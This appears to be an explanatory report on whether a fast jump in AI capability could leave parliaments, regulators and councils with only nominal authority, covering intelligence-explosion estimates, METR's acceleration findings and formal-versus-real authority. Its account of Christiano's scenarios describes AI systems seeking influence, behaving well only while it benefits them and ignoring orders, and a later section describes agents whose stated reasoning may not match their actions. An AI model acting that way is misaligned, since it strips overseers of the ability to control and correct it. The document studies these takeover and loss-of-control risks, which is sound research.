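# Could a rapid jump in AI capability make human institutions irrelevant?

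## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Since at least 1960, scientists and philosophers have argued over whether machines could take over the judgement that people now exercise through institutions. An institution is a lasting organisation or set of rules through which people make and enforce collective decisions, such as a parliament, a court, a regulator, a central bank or a company board. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has intensified the argument, much of which now concerns a possible capability jump, meaning a large rise in what AI can do that happens too quickly for institutions to complete a normal decision cycle. Some researchers fear that after such a jump, parliaments and regulators might go on meeting and signing papers while very little depended on their decisions, and that people might be unable to reverse the change.

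Something a little like this has already happened, on a very small scale and without a jump in capability, in Kingsland, Georgia, a city of some 20,000 people. In December 2025 the city manager, Lee Spell, had heard talk of a data centre and wanted rules in place. Spell found draft regulations from another Georgia county and asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to rewrite them as a Kingsland ordinance. It produced a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later the city council passed the ordinance 3–0. Before the vote, one member praised the work and admitted not knowing who had put it together. Steven Hsieh, who reported the story in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), examined an export of Spell's 1,974 chat sessions and found that ChatGPT had written and edited most of the document.

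Other texts passed faster. According to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), which summarises Hsieh's reporting, ChatGPT wrote an anti-discrimination policy from a single prompt, and it passed four days later with only the contact details changed. Nobody told the council before its votes that a chatbot had written the texts. Spell says that every ordinance gets human review, and also that the city will use ChatGPT's text unchanged if it needs no editing.

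The council still mattered completely in law, since a chatbot's draft binds nobody until the members vote for it, but it mattered much less to the substance of the data-centre ordinance, at least on the day of the vote. Although the council had shaped very little of the ordinance, it could still rescind it, and later did, as *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports. The city's water superintendent did not recognise one of ChatGPT's water fees and called another a mistake.

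### What institutions do

Kingsland's council gave up one part of its work and kept another, so the parts are worth looking at separately. Institutions gather information, set goals, make decisions, enforce them, and correct their mistakes. In Kingsland, a person set the goal, a chatbot did most of the drafting, and the council gave legal approval and made the corrections.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets, does all five jobs on a much larger scale and is introducing AI mainly in the first. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi (2026), said that the FCA was exploring AI as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where its staff handle a billion rows of data a day. By October 2026 the FCA had a more ambitious plan, described in Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*,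 to automate more of its supervisory work and intervene faster when problems appear. In a draft speech that month, summarised in EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026), Rathi suggested that AI could review cases, combine firms' returns with other intelligence, and flag gaps for staff, while human specialists would still make judgements about AI-driven market manipulation and risks to the whole financial system. Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation* also reports that the FCA intends to keep human decision-making at the core.

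If the FCA's plan were extended so that AI gathered the evidence, picked which firms to investigate, drafted the finding and proposed the penalty, and a human officer signed, the officer would still have formal authority, the legal right to decide. Real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome, would depend on whether the officer could ever find a good reason to refuse, and every document that might contain such a reason would come from the system under review. Resch's *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems* quotes Marlene Amstad of the Swiss regulator FINMA, who wants a "human in the loop" for all significant interventions. That rule would guarantee the officer's signature, but would not by itself ensure that the officer knew enough to withhold it.

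Correction deserves special attention because it makes it possible to recover from errors in any of the other jobs. Courts do much of the correcting. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports a warning from former US officials that judges may overturn federal rules if agencies used AI to make them. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a related worry that agencies will find such decisions harder to explain and defend. For now, these are problems for the agencies and a sign that the courts still act as a check. That check would weaken if judges came to rely on the same kind of AI to assess the agencies' reasons.

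Institutions also take time to act. Rathi gives the example of "buy now, pay later" credit, which took about six years to come under the FCA's rules. "Legislation will never keep up," he told his audience of technology and finance firms. But he added that the FCA had intervened before the six years were up, so an institution can act before new legislation passes.

### Three claims inside the word "irrelevant"

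When people say that AI could make human institutions irrelevant, they may be making any of three claims, or all of them at once:

- *The labour claim.* The economy no longer needs human work.
- *The decision claim.* Institutions keep their legal powers but no longer decide.
- *The permanence claim.* People can no longer change either of these facts.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. If AI did nearly all the work in a country but an elected parliament actually decided how to share the proceeds, the labour claim would be true and the decision claim false. Several authors doubt that such a parliament would keep its power for long, but that doubt is about what would happen next and needs its own argument.

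Kingsland is a small example of the opposite arrangement. Its council passed a law it had barely shaped, but the city still depended on human work and the council could rescind the law. For that one ordinance, the decision claim was nearly true, but the permanence claim was plainly false.

The permanence claim differs from the labour and decision claims because it concerns people's ability to change their situation more than the situation itself. People could lose that ability before either of the other claims comes true. For example, most adults might still have jobs and ministers might still make real choices, but power grids, hospitals and payments might all depend on AI systems that nobody could switch off without disaster, while competition pushes every firm and ministry to hand over a little more to AI each year. A society could also stop needing human labour, dislike the result and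 reverse it through legislation.

Evidence for one claim may therefore be of little use in judging another. Nobody could have learned from unemployment figures who wrote Kingsland's ordinances. Widespread use of AI in government doesn't show who makes the decisions, either. Transformer cites figures showing that more than 40% of US public-sector employees used AI tools at work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024. As Hsieh points out, we can learn almost nothing from those figures about how employees used the tools.

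### The AI terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. *Superintelligence* is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Neither term implies a robot body, consciousness, or any particular goal.

An *AI agent* can make decisions and carry them out, for instance by moving a customer's idle cash into an account that pays more interest. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) contrasts agents with generative AI, which produces text, code or images when somebody prompts it. Spell used ChatGPT as generative AI, to write text that a person then put on the council's agenda, but an agent with the right access could have done both.

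Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes about "powerful AI" instead of AGI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Amodei means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can use a computer in all the ways a remote employee can. The system would run as millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world might slow it down. These copies would outnumber a regulator's staff and work faster than they do. In January 2026 Amodei thought that powerful AI might be one to two years away, or considerably further.

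As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems have proved famous open conjectures, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. These systems still fall short of AGI as defined above, which covers essentially all cognitive work, not only work whose answers a computer can readily check.

The last term, *alignment*, has two senses that are easy to confuse. An AI system is aligned to the degree that it pursues what its designers or users intend. A social system, such as an economy, a state or a culture, is aligned to the degree that it produces what people want. Suppose an AI sells loans exactly as its owner, a lender, intended. The AI is well aligned, but if the lending business as a whole leaves borrowers worse off, the economy is to that extent badly aligned, and better engineering of the AI will not help.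 *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in both senses and rests much of its case on the difference between them. It argues that making each AI system faithful to its designers would not be enough to keep society responsive to people.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that machines can act too fast for people to correct them. Many people at the time assumed that a machine can only return what its makers put in, and therefore stays open to human correction. Wiener disagreed, citing a draughts program that adjusted its own strategy from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand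 any machine they build, but if understanding takes longer than the machine takes to act, their criticism comes too late to matter.

Wiener also saw that the power to stop a machine is not enough if the operator doesn't find out in time that it should be stopped. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease of the nervous system in which a patient's muscles may work well but send no reliable signal about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. His commercial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Similarly, the FCA officer who signs whatever the system prepares has the legal power to refuse but lacks the information to know when to use it.

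Wiener did not think any of this was inevitable. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness", the habit of being so dazzled by the word "machine" that people stop asking which tasks to give machines and which to keep for themselves.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave a reason to expect a different kind of speed. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, but on the condition that it be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People often leave out this condition when they quote him, though Gizmodo includes it.

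*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, developed the scenario of a sudden takeover. In this scenario, a machine that quickly overtakes humanity might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overcome all rivals combined.

In the essay *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that failure would come through a rapid jump in AI capability. Christiano distinguished goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes or more wealth on paper, from the goals behind them, such as less crime or effective control over resources. AI trained by trial and error is very good at pursuing the measurable goals. Christiano argued that as AI takes on more work, police forces might come to produce a feeling of security instead of safety, and companies a profit figure instead of value, while humans lost the ability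 to steer society by reasoning. Because people really would be getting richer for a while, there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

In the essay's second, harsher part, some AI systems might learn to seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while it benefited them. Leaders could then discover that they had only "nominal authority". For example, a general might give an order and the automated force might ignore it. Christiano's scenarios all assume that researchers fail to solve AI alignment, so they are narrower than the later argument from Kulveit and colleagues. When asked about reversing the change in a podcast interview, AXRP (2021), he said that once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees, almost everyone who does anything is an AI that does not want the change rolled back, and people have no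 other workforce to turn to.

Kulveit and colleagues gave the slow version its current name, gradual disempowerment, and argued that it could happen without a jump in capability or any AI that schemes for power.

This history leaves two routes by which people might lose control. On the sudden route, AI improves so fast that a system, or whoever commands it, can override institutions before they can respond. On the gradual route, firms and governments hand over one task after another, each for a sensible local reason, until the people nominally in charge can no longer steer. A rapid jump matters to both routes. Christiano expected fast progress to make the gradual problems worse, and thought that if progress were fast enough, much the same problems would occur inside a single AI laboratory instead of across the world. The gradual route can also end abruptly if, after years of growing dependence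 on AI, a war or serious cyberattack sets off a chain of automation failures from which people cannot recover.

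## What a rapid capability jump is and how fast it could be

The same advance in AI could be a capability jump for a national regulator but not for a small city, if the regulator takes longer to respond. Kingsland's council took less than three months to turn a chatbot's draft into law, while "buy now, pay later" credit took about six years to come under the FCA's rules. If AI advanced a great deal over two years, the council would have time to pass an ordinance, see how it worked and amend it. The FCA, if it needed new legislation, might still be waiting for powers to regulate the systems that existed before the advance.

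AI can change a great deal in six years, even if progress doesn't speed up. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) notes that it took about three years to get from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that mostly produced rambling text, to ChatGPT, and about three more to get from ChatGPT to o3, which reasons through a problem before answering. A regulator on the six-year timetable could have started work when GPT-2 was new and finished when o3 was.

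How an advance happens matters as well as its size. In a discontinuity, one model is far more capable than the last, so earlier trends give no warning. In fast continuous growth, new models come out in quick succession, each only somewhat better than the one before. A regulator could see this coming and still act too slowly. A jump in deployment happens when people suddenly use AI much more although its abilities have hardly changed, for example because a government gives every office a system that has been on sale for a year.

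Most of the measured progress so far looks like fast continuous growth. The evaluation group METR tracks how long the software tasks that AI can complete would take a skilled person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's early 2026 update, that length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The analysis also gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Companies had been quickly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they can't sustain that rate of increase once this training takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets.

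An advance in AI can appear as a jump on one measure and not show up on another. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting unseen text after their initial training, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning.

Deployment figures such as revenue can mislead in a different way, because the industry's total can grow faster even if no company does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a 2026 post, the writer Benjamin Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part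 of it. Revenue is also a poor measure of ability, since many organisations take years to adopt tools that already exist.

### How AI research could feed on itself

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, sets out the most developed argument for a jump in ability. The argument concerns fast continuous growth and doesn't require a discontinuity. Good's intelligence explosion involved machines designing better machines of every kind. Eth and Davidson consider a narrower case, in which the stock of computer chips stays fixed and only the software improves. "Software" here means everything apart from the chips, including the model's design, the training method, the data, and the tools and prompts around the finished system.

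The loop starts when AI can do every task in AI research. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, a company can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson put the number at probably hundreds of thousands in early 2025, and expected many millions within a few years. The company sets these copies to work on AI research, and they find better software. The same chips can then run more copies, or more capable ones, which find further improvements. This doesn't require building any factories, so the loop could run much faster than one that depended on new chips.

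Researchers find the easy improvements first, which works against the loop. Eth and Davidson illustrate the two effects with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, they will take three months to write them. If the one after that needs 18, four researchers will take four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half, and at that rate of increase each later doubling is quicker still.

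Software progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the work needed for each doubling. Researchers measure this with *r*, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last. At exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long, and below 1 the doublings get slower and the explosion gradually stops.

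### A worked example

Suppose that the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months and that researchers working in parallel lose nothing by it, so that twice as many get twice as much done. These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Each doubling time is then the last one multiplied by 2^(1/*r* − 1), which gives the following times in months:

| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
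|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | about 16 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 8.0 | about 29 |

Five doublings make software 32 times as efficient. A fairly small difference in *r* changes how long they take from 16 months to 29, and the gap widens with every further doubling. At *r* = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that, if nothing intervened, software would become infinitely efficient within 37 months. That can't happen, so any serious model needs a ceiling on efficiency, with *r* falling as software approaches it.

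Researchers also duplicate each other's work, and some steps have to wait for others. To allow for this, Davidson and Houlden multiply the exponent by a number *p*, which they put at about 0.3. With that change, five doublings take about 19 months at *r* = 1.2 and 22 months at *r* = 0.8. The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and *p* determines how sharply.

Even a fizzle could be too fast for most legislatures to respond to. Eth and Davidson give an example in which AI can already do all AI research, *r* = 0.7, and software efficiency first doubles in one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. With *r* = 3, the three doublings after the first would take 19 days, 12 days and fewer than eight days.

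### Estimating r from past research

Nobody has observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so Eth and Davidson estimate *r* from research done by people. They compare how fast software improved in a field with how fast the research effort grew. Their best evidence is an analysis of image recognition by the research group Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers as a stand-in for effort. The computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4.

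The central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for allocating resources), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson gave these estimates less weight because the fields are less relevant to the most advanced AI.

Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate to between 1 and 4, since efficiency figures miss many improvements in what AI can do. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the critical value of 1, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and automated researchers would not. They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if people did nothing to prevent it, and that nobody could be confident either way.

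### How many years of progress could fit into one

Davidson and Houlden took the next step and asked how large the explosion would be. They imagined a company replacing each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They then ran many simulations, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from ranges they thought reasonable:

- Software progress at first becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8.
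- The starting value of *r* lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can improve by between 6 and 16 further factors of ten before it reaches its limits, and *r* falls steadily to zero along the way.

In about 60% of the simulations, AI made more progress in one year than it would in three years at recent rates. In about 20%, it made more than ten years' worth in one year. The estimated chance of making three years' worth in four months was about 40%. Making thirty years' worth in one year would require a different kind of AI or an implausible amount of room for improvement.

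These percentages apply only if a company has already automated all its AI research, so they are not the chance that a jump will happen. Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses to understand a new system, check its safety or take legal advice, which leaves out the institutions whose response is at issue. They hold the number of chips fixed, although companies would probably keep buying more, so the estimate is cautious in that respect.

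Much of the 60% comes from the initial boost. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from more computing power. If software progress becomes eight times as fast while the chip supply stays fixed, AI as a whole advances four times as fast, more than enough for three years of progress in one. Software progress then only has to avoid slowing down too soon, which is possible even if *r* is somewhat below 1. Ten years in one is harder because progress must keep accelerating for a long time.

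The median of 1.2 for *r* is sensitive to the adjustments behind it. Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 measured for image recognition, double it because more efficient training can produce a more capable model, and raise it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new sizes of computer to explore, and to 1.2 because people will have used up some of the easy ideas before automation arrives. If the other adjustments stay in proportion, *r* comes to about 0.6 without the doubling, 0.8 without the improvements made after the main training, and 2.1 without the adjustment for new sizes of computer.

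Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers, but they did check whether the broad result survived some changes to the model. When they had the automated researchers use part of each gain to shorten training runs, the results barely changed. When AI took over research gradually instead of all at once, the chance of three years of progress in one stayed at about 60%, but the chance of ten years in one rose to 32%, probably because that version started with more favourable values for *r* and for the distance to the limits.

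### Would a shortage of computing power stop it?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A million automated researchers sharing the chips that once served a thousand people might spend most of their time waiting. Davidson and Houlden include this problem in their model, so in their basic formula 900 times as much thinking speeds up software progress by only about 15 times. But they had to guess how much computing power matters, and they give thinking and experiments equal weight. If thinking had a weight of one third and their other central values stayed the same, *r* would drop from 1.2 to 0.8. They also assume that extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments to some degree. If it can't, the supply of chips limits how fast software can improve, however many researchers there are.

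Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more experiments each year. Automated researchers could also choose better experiments, catch errors before an experiment starts, and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

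Small experiments don't always predict what works at a large scale, though. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and described many innovations that look good at a small scale but not at a large one. The reverse also occurs, which has led to a more technical objection. Some innovations are *scale-dependent*, meaning they help more as training runs get larger. In runs of 10^15 operations, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about a sixth of the computing power of the older design it replaced. In runs 30 times as large, it needed only about a twenty-sixth. Projected to the size of recent training runs, the total efficiency gain since the older design exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two changes.

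If that is right, much of what looked like a steady supply of new ideas came from companies using a few old ideas on ever larger computers. An explosion with a fixed number of chips would lack that source of progress, so estimates of *r* based on the past would be too high. But the objection itself relies on a large extrapolation, from experiments that stopped at 10^18 operations to 10^23.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the objection lowers *r* but thinks the effect is small. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress by comparing each new model with one from a few months or a year before, so training runs have had little time to grow. In an invented example, a company calculates that its 2026 methods are about three times as efficient as its 2025 methods, and finds that they are still 2.5 times as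 efficient when both are tested at the 2025 scale. Only the companies can say whether the real figures are similar, and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

Better data is another possible source of the gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with different combinations of methods and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. This could help an explosion if automated researchers can produce excellent training data without more chips, or hinder it if good data takes a lot of computing power to make. The models were all small and were tested mostly on easy multiple-choice questions, so the ratio may not hold for the largest models.

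All these disputes stem from a shortage of good measurements. The estimates Epoch AI collected of yearly gains in software efficiency range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including error bars. The essay's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Many estimates of *r* had assumed about threefold, which probably biased them downward. But they also ignored the part of software progress that came from larger training runs, which probably biased them upward. On balance, the essay revises the likelihood of a software explosion downward but does not rule one out.

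### The evidence of 2026

By 2026, people could look for early signs of the loop inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Amodei sees data that outsiders can't, but he was also arguing for slowing down, and Anthropic had recently been more guarded. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2.

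METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided a more independent check in November. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal records and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main index of capabilities, progress was 1.9 times as fast, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) translates into roughly two years of earlier progress in one. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

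This is the best evidence so far that the first part of the loop works, but it is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if research speed did double, we couldn't infer *r* from that alone, because AI tools could make research twice as fast once and then leave it at the new speed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, but the disputes about *r* concern longer periods.

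Measures of how much work AI does can exaggerate its effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If models improved about twice as fast while engineers merged eight times as much code, then the amount of code was probably not the main limit on research.

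Choosing the right experiments may matter more. Researchers call this skill research taste, and it includes designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses and interpreting ambiguous results. Taste matters for a jump because it lets a researcher learn more from less computing power, according to *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure it in language models. AI with good taste would therefore strengthen Eth and Davidson's reply about scarce chips. But it could not fully replace large experiments if the benefits of some innovations appear only in very large training runs.

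Companies also track progress through pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its initial training. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve, which has fallen over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan considers the loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds later, which was most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. The curve also doesn't show whether people or AI systems found the improvements.

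OpenAI published the loss, a measure of prediction error, for 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, on parts of its own code that the models had not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. That looks like fast continuous growth that suddenly got faster, although the evidence is a few months of data from one company and one kind of text. A larger training run can lower the error just as better software can, so the acceleration alone doesn't prove that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

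An institution that plans ahead can also be unprepared for faster growth. Suppose a ministry expected the length of tasks that AI can complete to keep tripling each year, as it did before 2024, but it instead grew tenfold a year, the rate in *METR Time Horizons*. After two years, AI would be completing tasks about 11 times as long as the ministry had planned for.

People can make errors like these even without an explosion, because steady exponential growth also surprises anyone who expects next year's gain to match this year's. The cause may make little difference to an institution at first, since the ministry would have too little time to prepare whether or not *r* was above 1.

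## How an institution can keep its powers and stop deciding

A ministry that AI overtakes in this way keeps its legal powers but may lose control of its decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers a theory of how this can happen between a superior and a subordinate. A superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's choice. But if the subordinate knows much more, and the two want fairly similar things, the superior usually does better to approve the proposal than to risk picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although nobody has changed the rules.

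In organisations run entirely by people, those with formal power often leave the decisions to others. Aghion and Tirole note that shareholders have limited control over a company's board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that the executives often approve whatever their divisions send them. A country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. Officials who rubber-stamp AI decisions would be doing much the same, except that their subordinates would no longer be people whose cooperation the state needs.

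### Why better advice gets less scrutiny

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate choose one project from several. The superior finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the best project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to the superior on average. Here *α* is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests agree. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Leaving out the cost of gathering information, the superior can expect:

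*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

The subordinate effectively decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, which rises as the subordinate learns more and the superior learns less. The formula also implies that a superior gains *B*(1 − *eα*) from being informed instead of ignorant.

Suppose the best outcome is worth 100 points to an official. A human adviser finds an answer 60% of the time, and the adviser's favourites are worth 70% of the best outcome. Being informed is worth 58 points. If an AI system replaces the adviser and both figures rise to 95%, being informed is worth only about 10 points. If studying a file takes time the official values at 20 points, the official should study the human's proposals but sign the AI system's unread.

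This would do little harm if the official were right about *α*. The superior in the model knows how well the two sets of interests agree, but a real official has to estimate how well an AI system serves the institution's purposes, and the obvious way is to check its work. An official who stops checking because the system has been reliable may not notice when it becomes less reliable.

Aghion and Tirole also found that losing some control has a benefit, because subordinates who expect their superiors to overrule them less often have more reason to look for good projects. That hardly applies to a chatbot, which produces drafts at the same rate however many of them people reject. But AI can create two of the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. It can give superiors too much to supervise, so that they can't study every proposal, and it can make decisions so urgent that they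 have no time to investigate.

### Where the loop breaks

An institution also has to keep adjusting its decisions as circumstances change. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and describes this adjustment as a loop. The institution senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. Then it senses again, partly to find out what its intervention did.

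Such a loop isn't enough if the institution faces more kinds of problems than it can respond to. This is the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks requisite variety, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues mention that in 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so it had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident occurred at other times.

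Ashby's law concerns the responses a system actually makes, which may be far fewer than those it could make. An officer who has the power to refuse proposals but never uses it has, in effect, only one response to them.

AI can break the loop at any stage. Sensing fails when AI produces more than people can read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent generates plans, tool choices, exchanges with other programs and finished work faster than anyone can review them. People who must approve step after step get "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. An institution that could review any one of these outputs may be unable to review them all, just as an organisation that can easily answer one freedom of information request may be unable to answer 1,000 at once.

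People can't decide well when they can't follow the AI's reasoning, because they need a good model of whatever they are trying to influence. Mitchell and colleagues say that even a simple question, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be unanswerable in practice, and that an agent's stated reasoning may not match what drove its actions. An official could have every document and plenty of time to read them, and still be unable to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

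Even the right intervention fails if it comes too late. Suppose officials take 18 months to make a rule, and they design it for the AI available on the first day. If AI capability, measured on some index, doubles every three months, it will double six times before the rule takes effect, making AI 2^6, or 64, times as capable. If capability doubles once a year, AI will be 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as capable. If capability grows as fast as the length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown recently, AI will be about 32 times as capable.

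How much this matters depends on the rule. A list of approved uses for one model might be worthless by the time it took effect. But a law that makes banks pay for any losses their AI causes customers could work just as well for AI that was 64 times as capable.

Officials could start earlier, but they would know less about what they were regulating. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complains that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. Yet he also defends Anthropic's decision to ask only for transparency rules at first. He argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so binding rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks.

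Amodei now wants a system modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which AI companies must have their most advanced models tested and the government can block or reverse a release. A regulator with permanent powers like these wouldn't need a new law for each new model, but it would still need staff who could understand the test results.

### The argument for delegation

None of this explains why an institution would let its own judgement become a formality. One explanation is that each step towards that result looks sensible:

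1. AI advice becomes better, on average, than the judgement of the officials who receive it.
2. Officials who overrule the advice therefore get worse results on average.
3. Institutions that put up with worse results lose out to rivals that delegate.
4. Human review therefore becomes a formality, even where the law requires it.

AI already gives better answers than people in some official work. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits such as food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food-stamp rules. The 31 who had no help from AI got 49% right. A commercial chatbot built for this kind of work got 85% right on the study's full set of questions.

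The evidence about judges is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the algorithm. The paper also cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm they were using. But the algorithm in the trial was a simple risk score, so it is a poor guide to what the best AI of 2026 could do.

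Gosciak and colleagues also measured how much accuracy people lose by overruling good advice. They gave the other 94 caseworkers chatbot suggestions and controlled how many were correct, from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers whose suggestions were at least 96% accurate got 76% of the questions right, compared with 49% for those without suggestions. They would have scored about 20 percentage points higher by accepting every suggestion. A manager who looked only at these averages might tell staff to do that.

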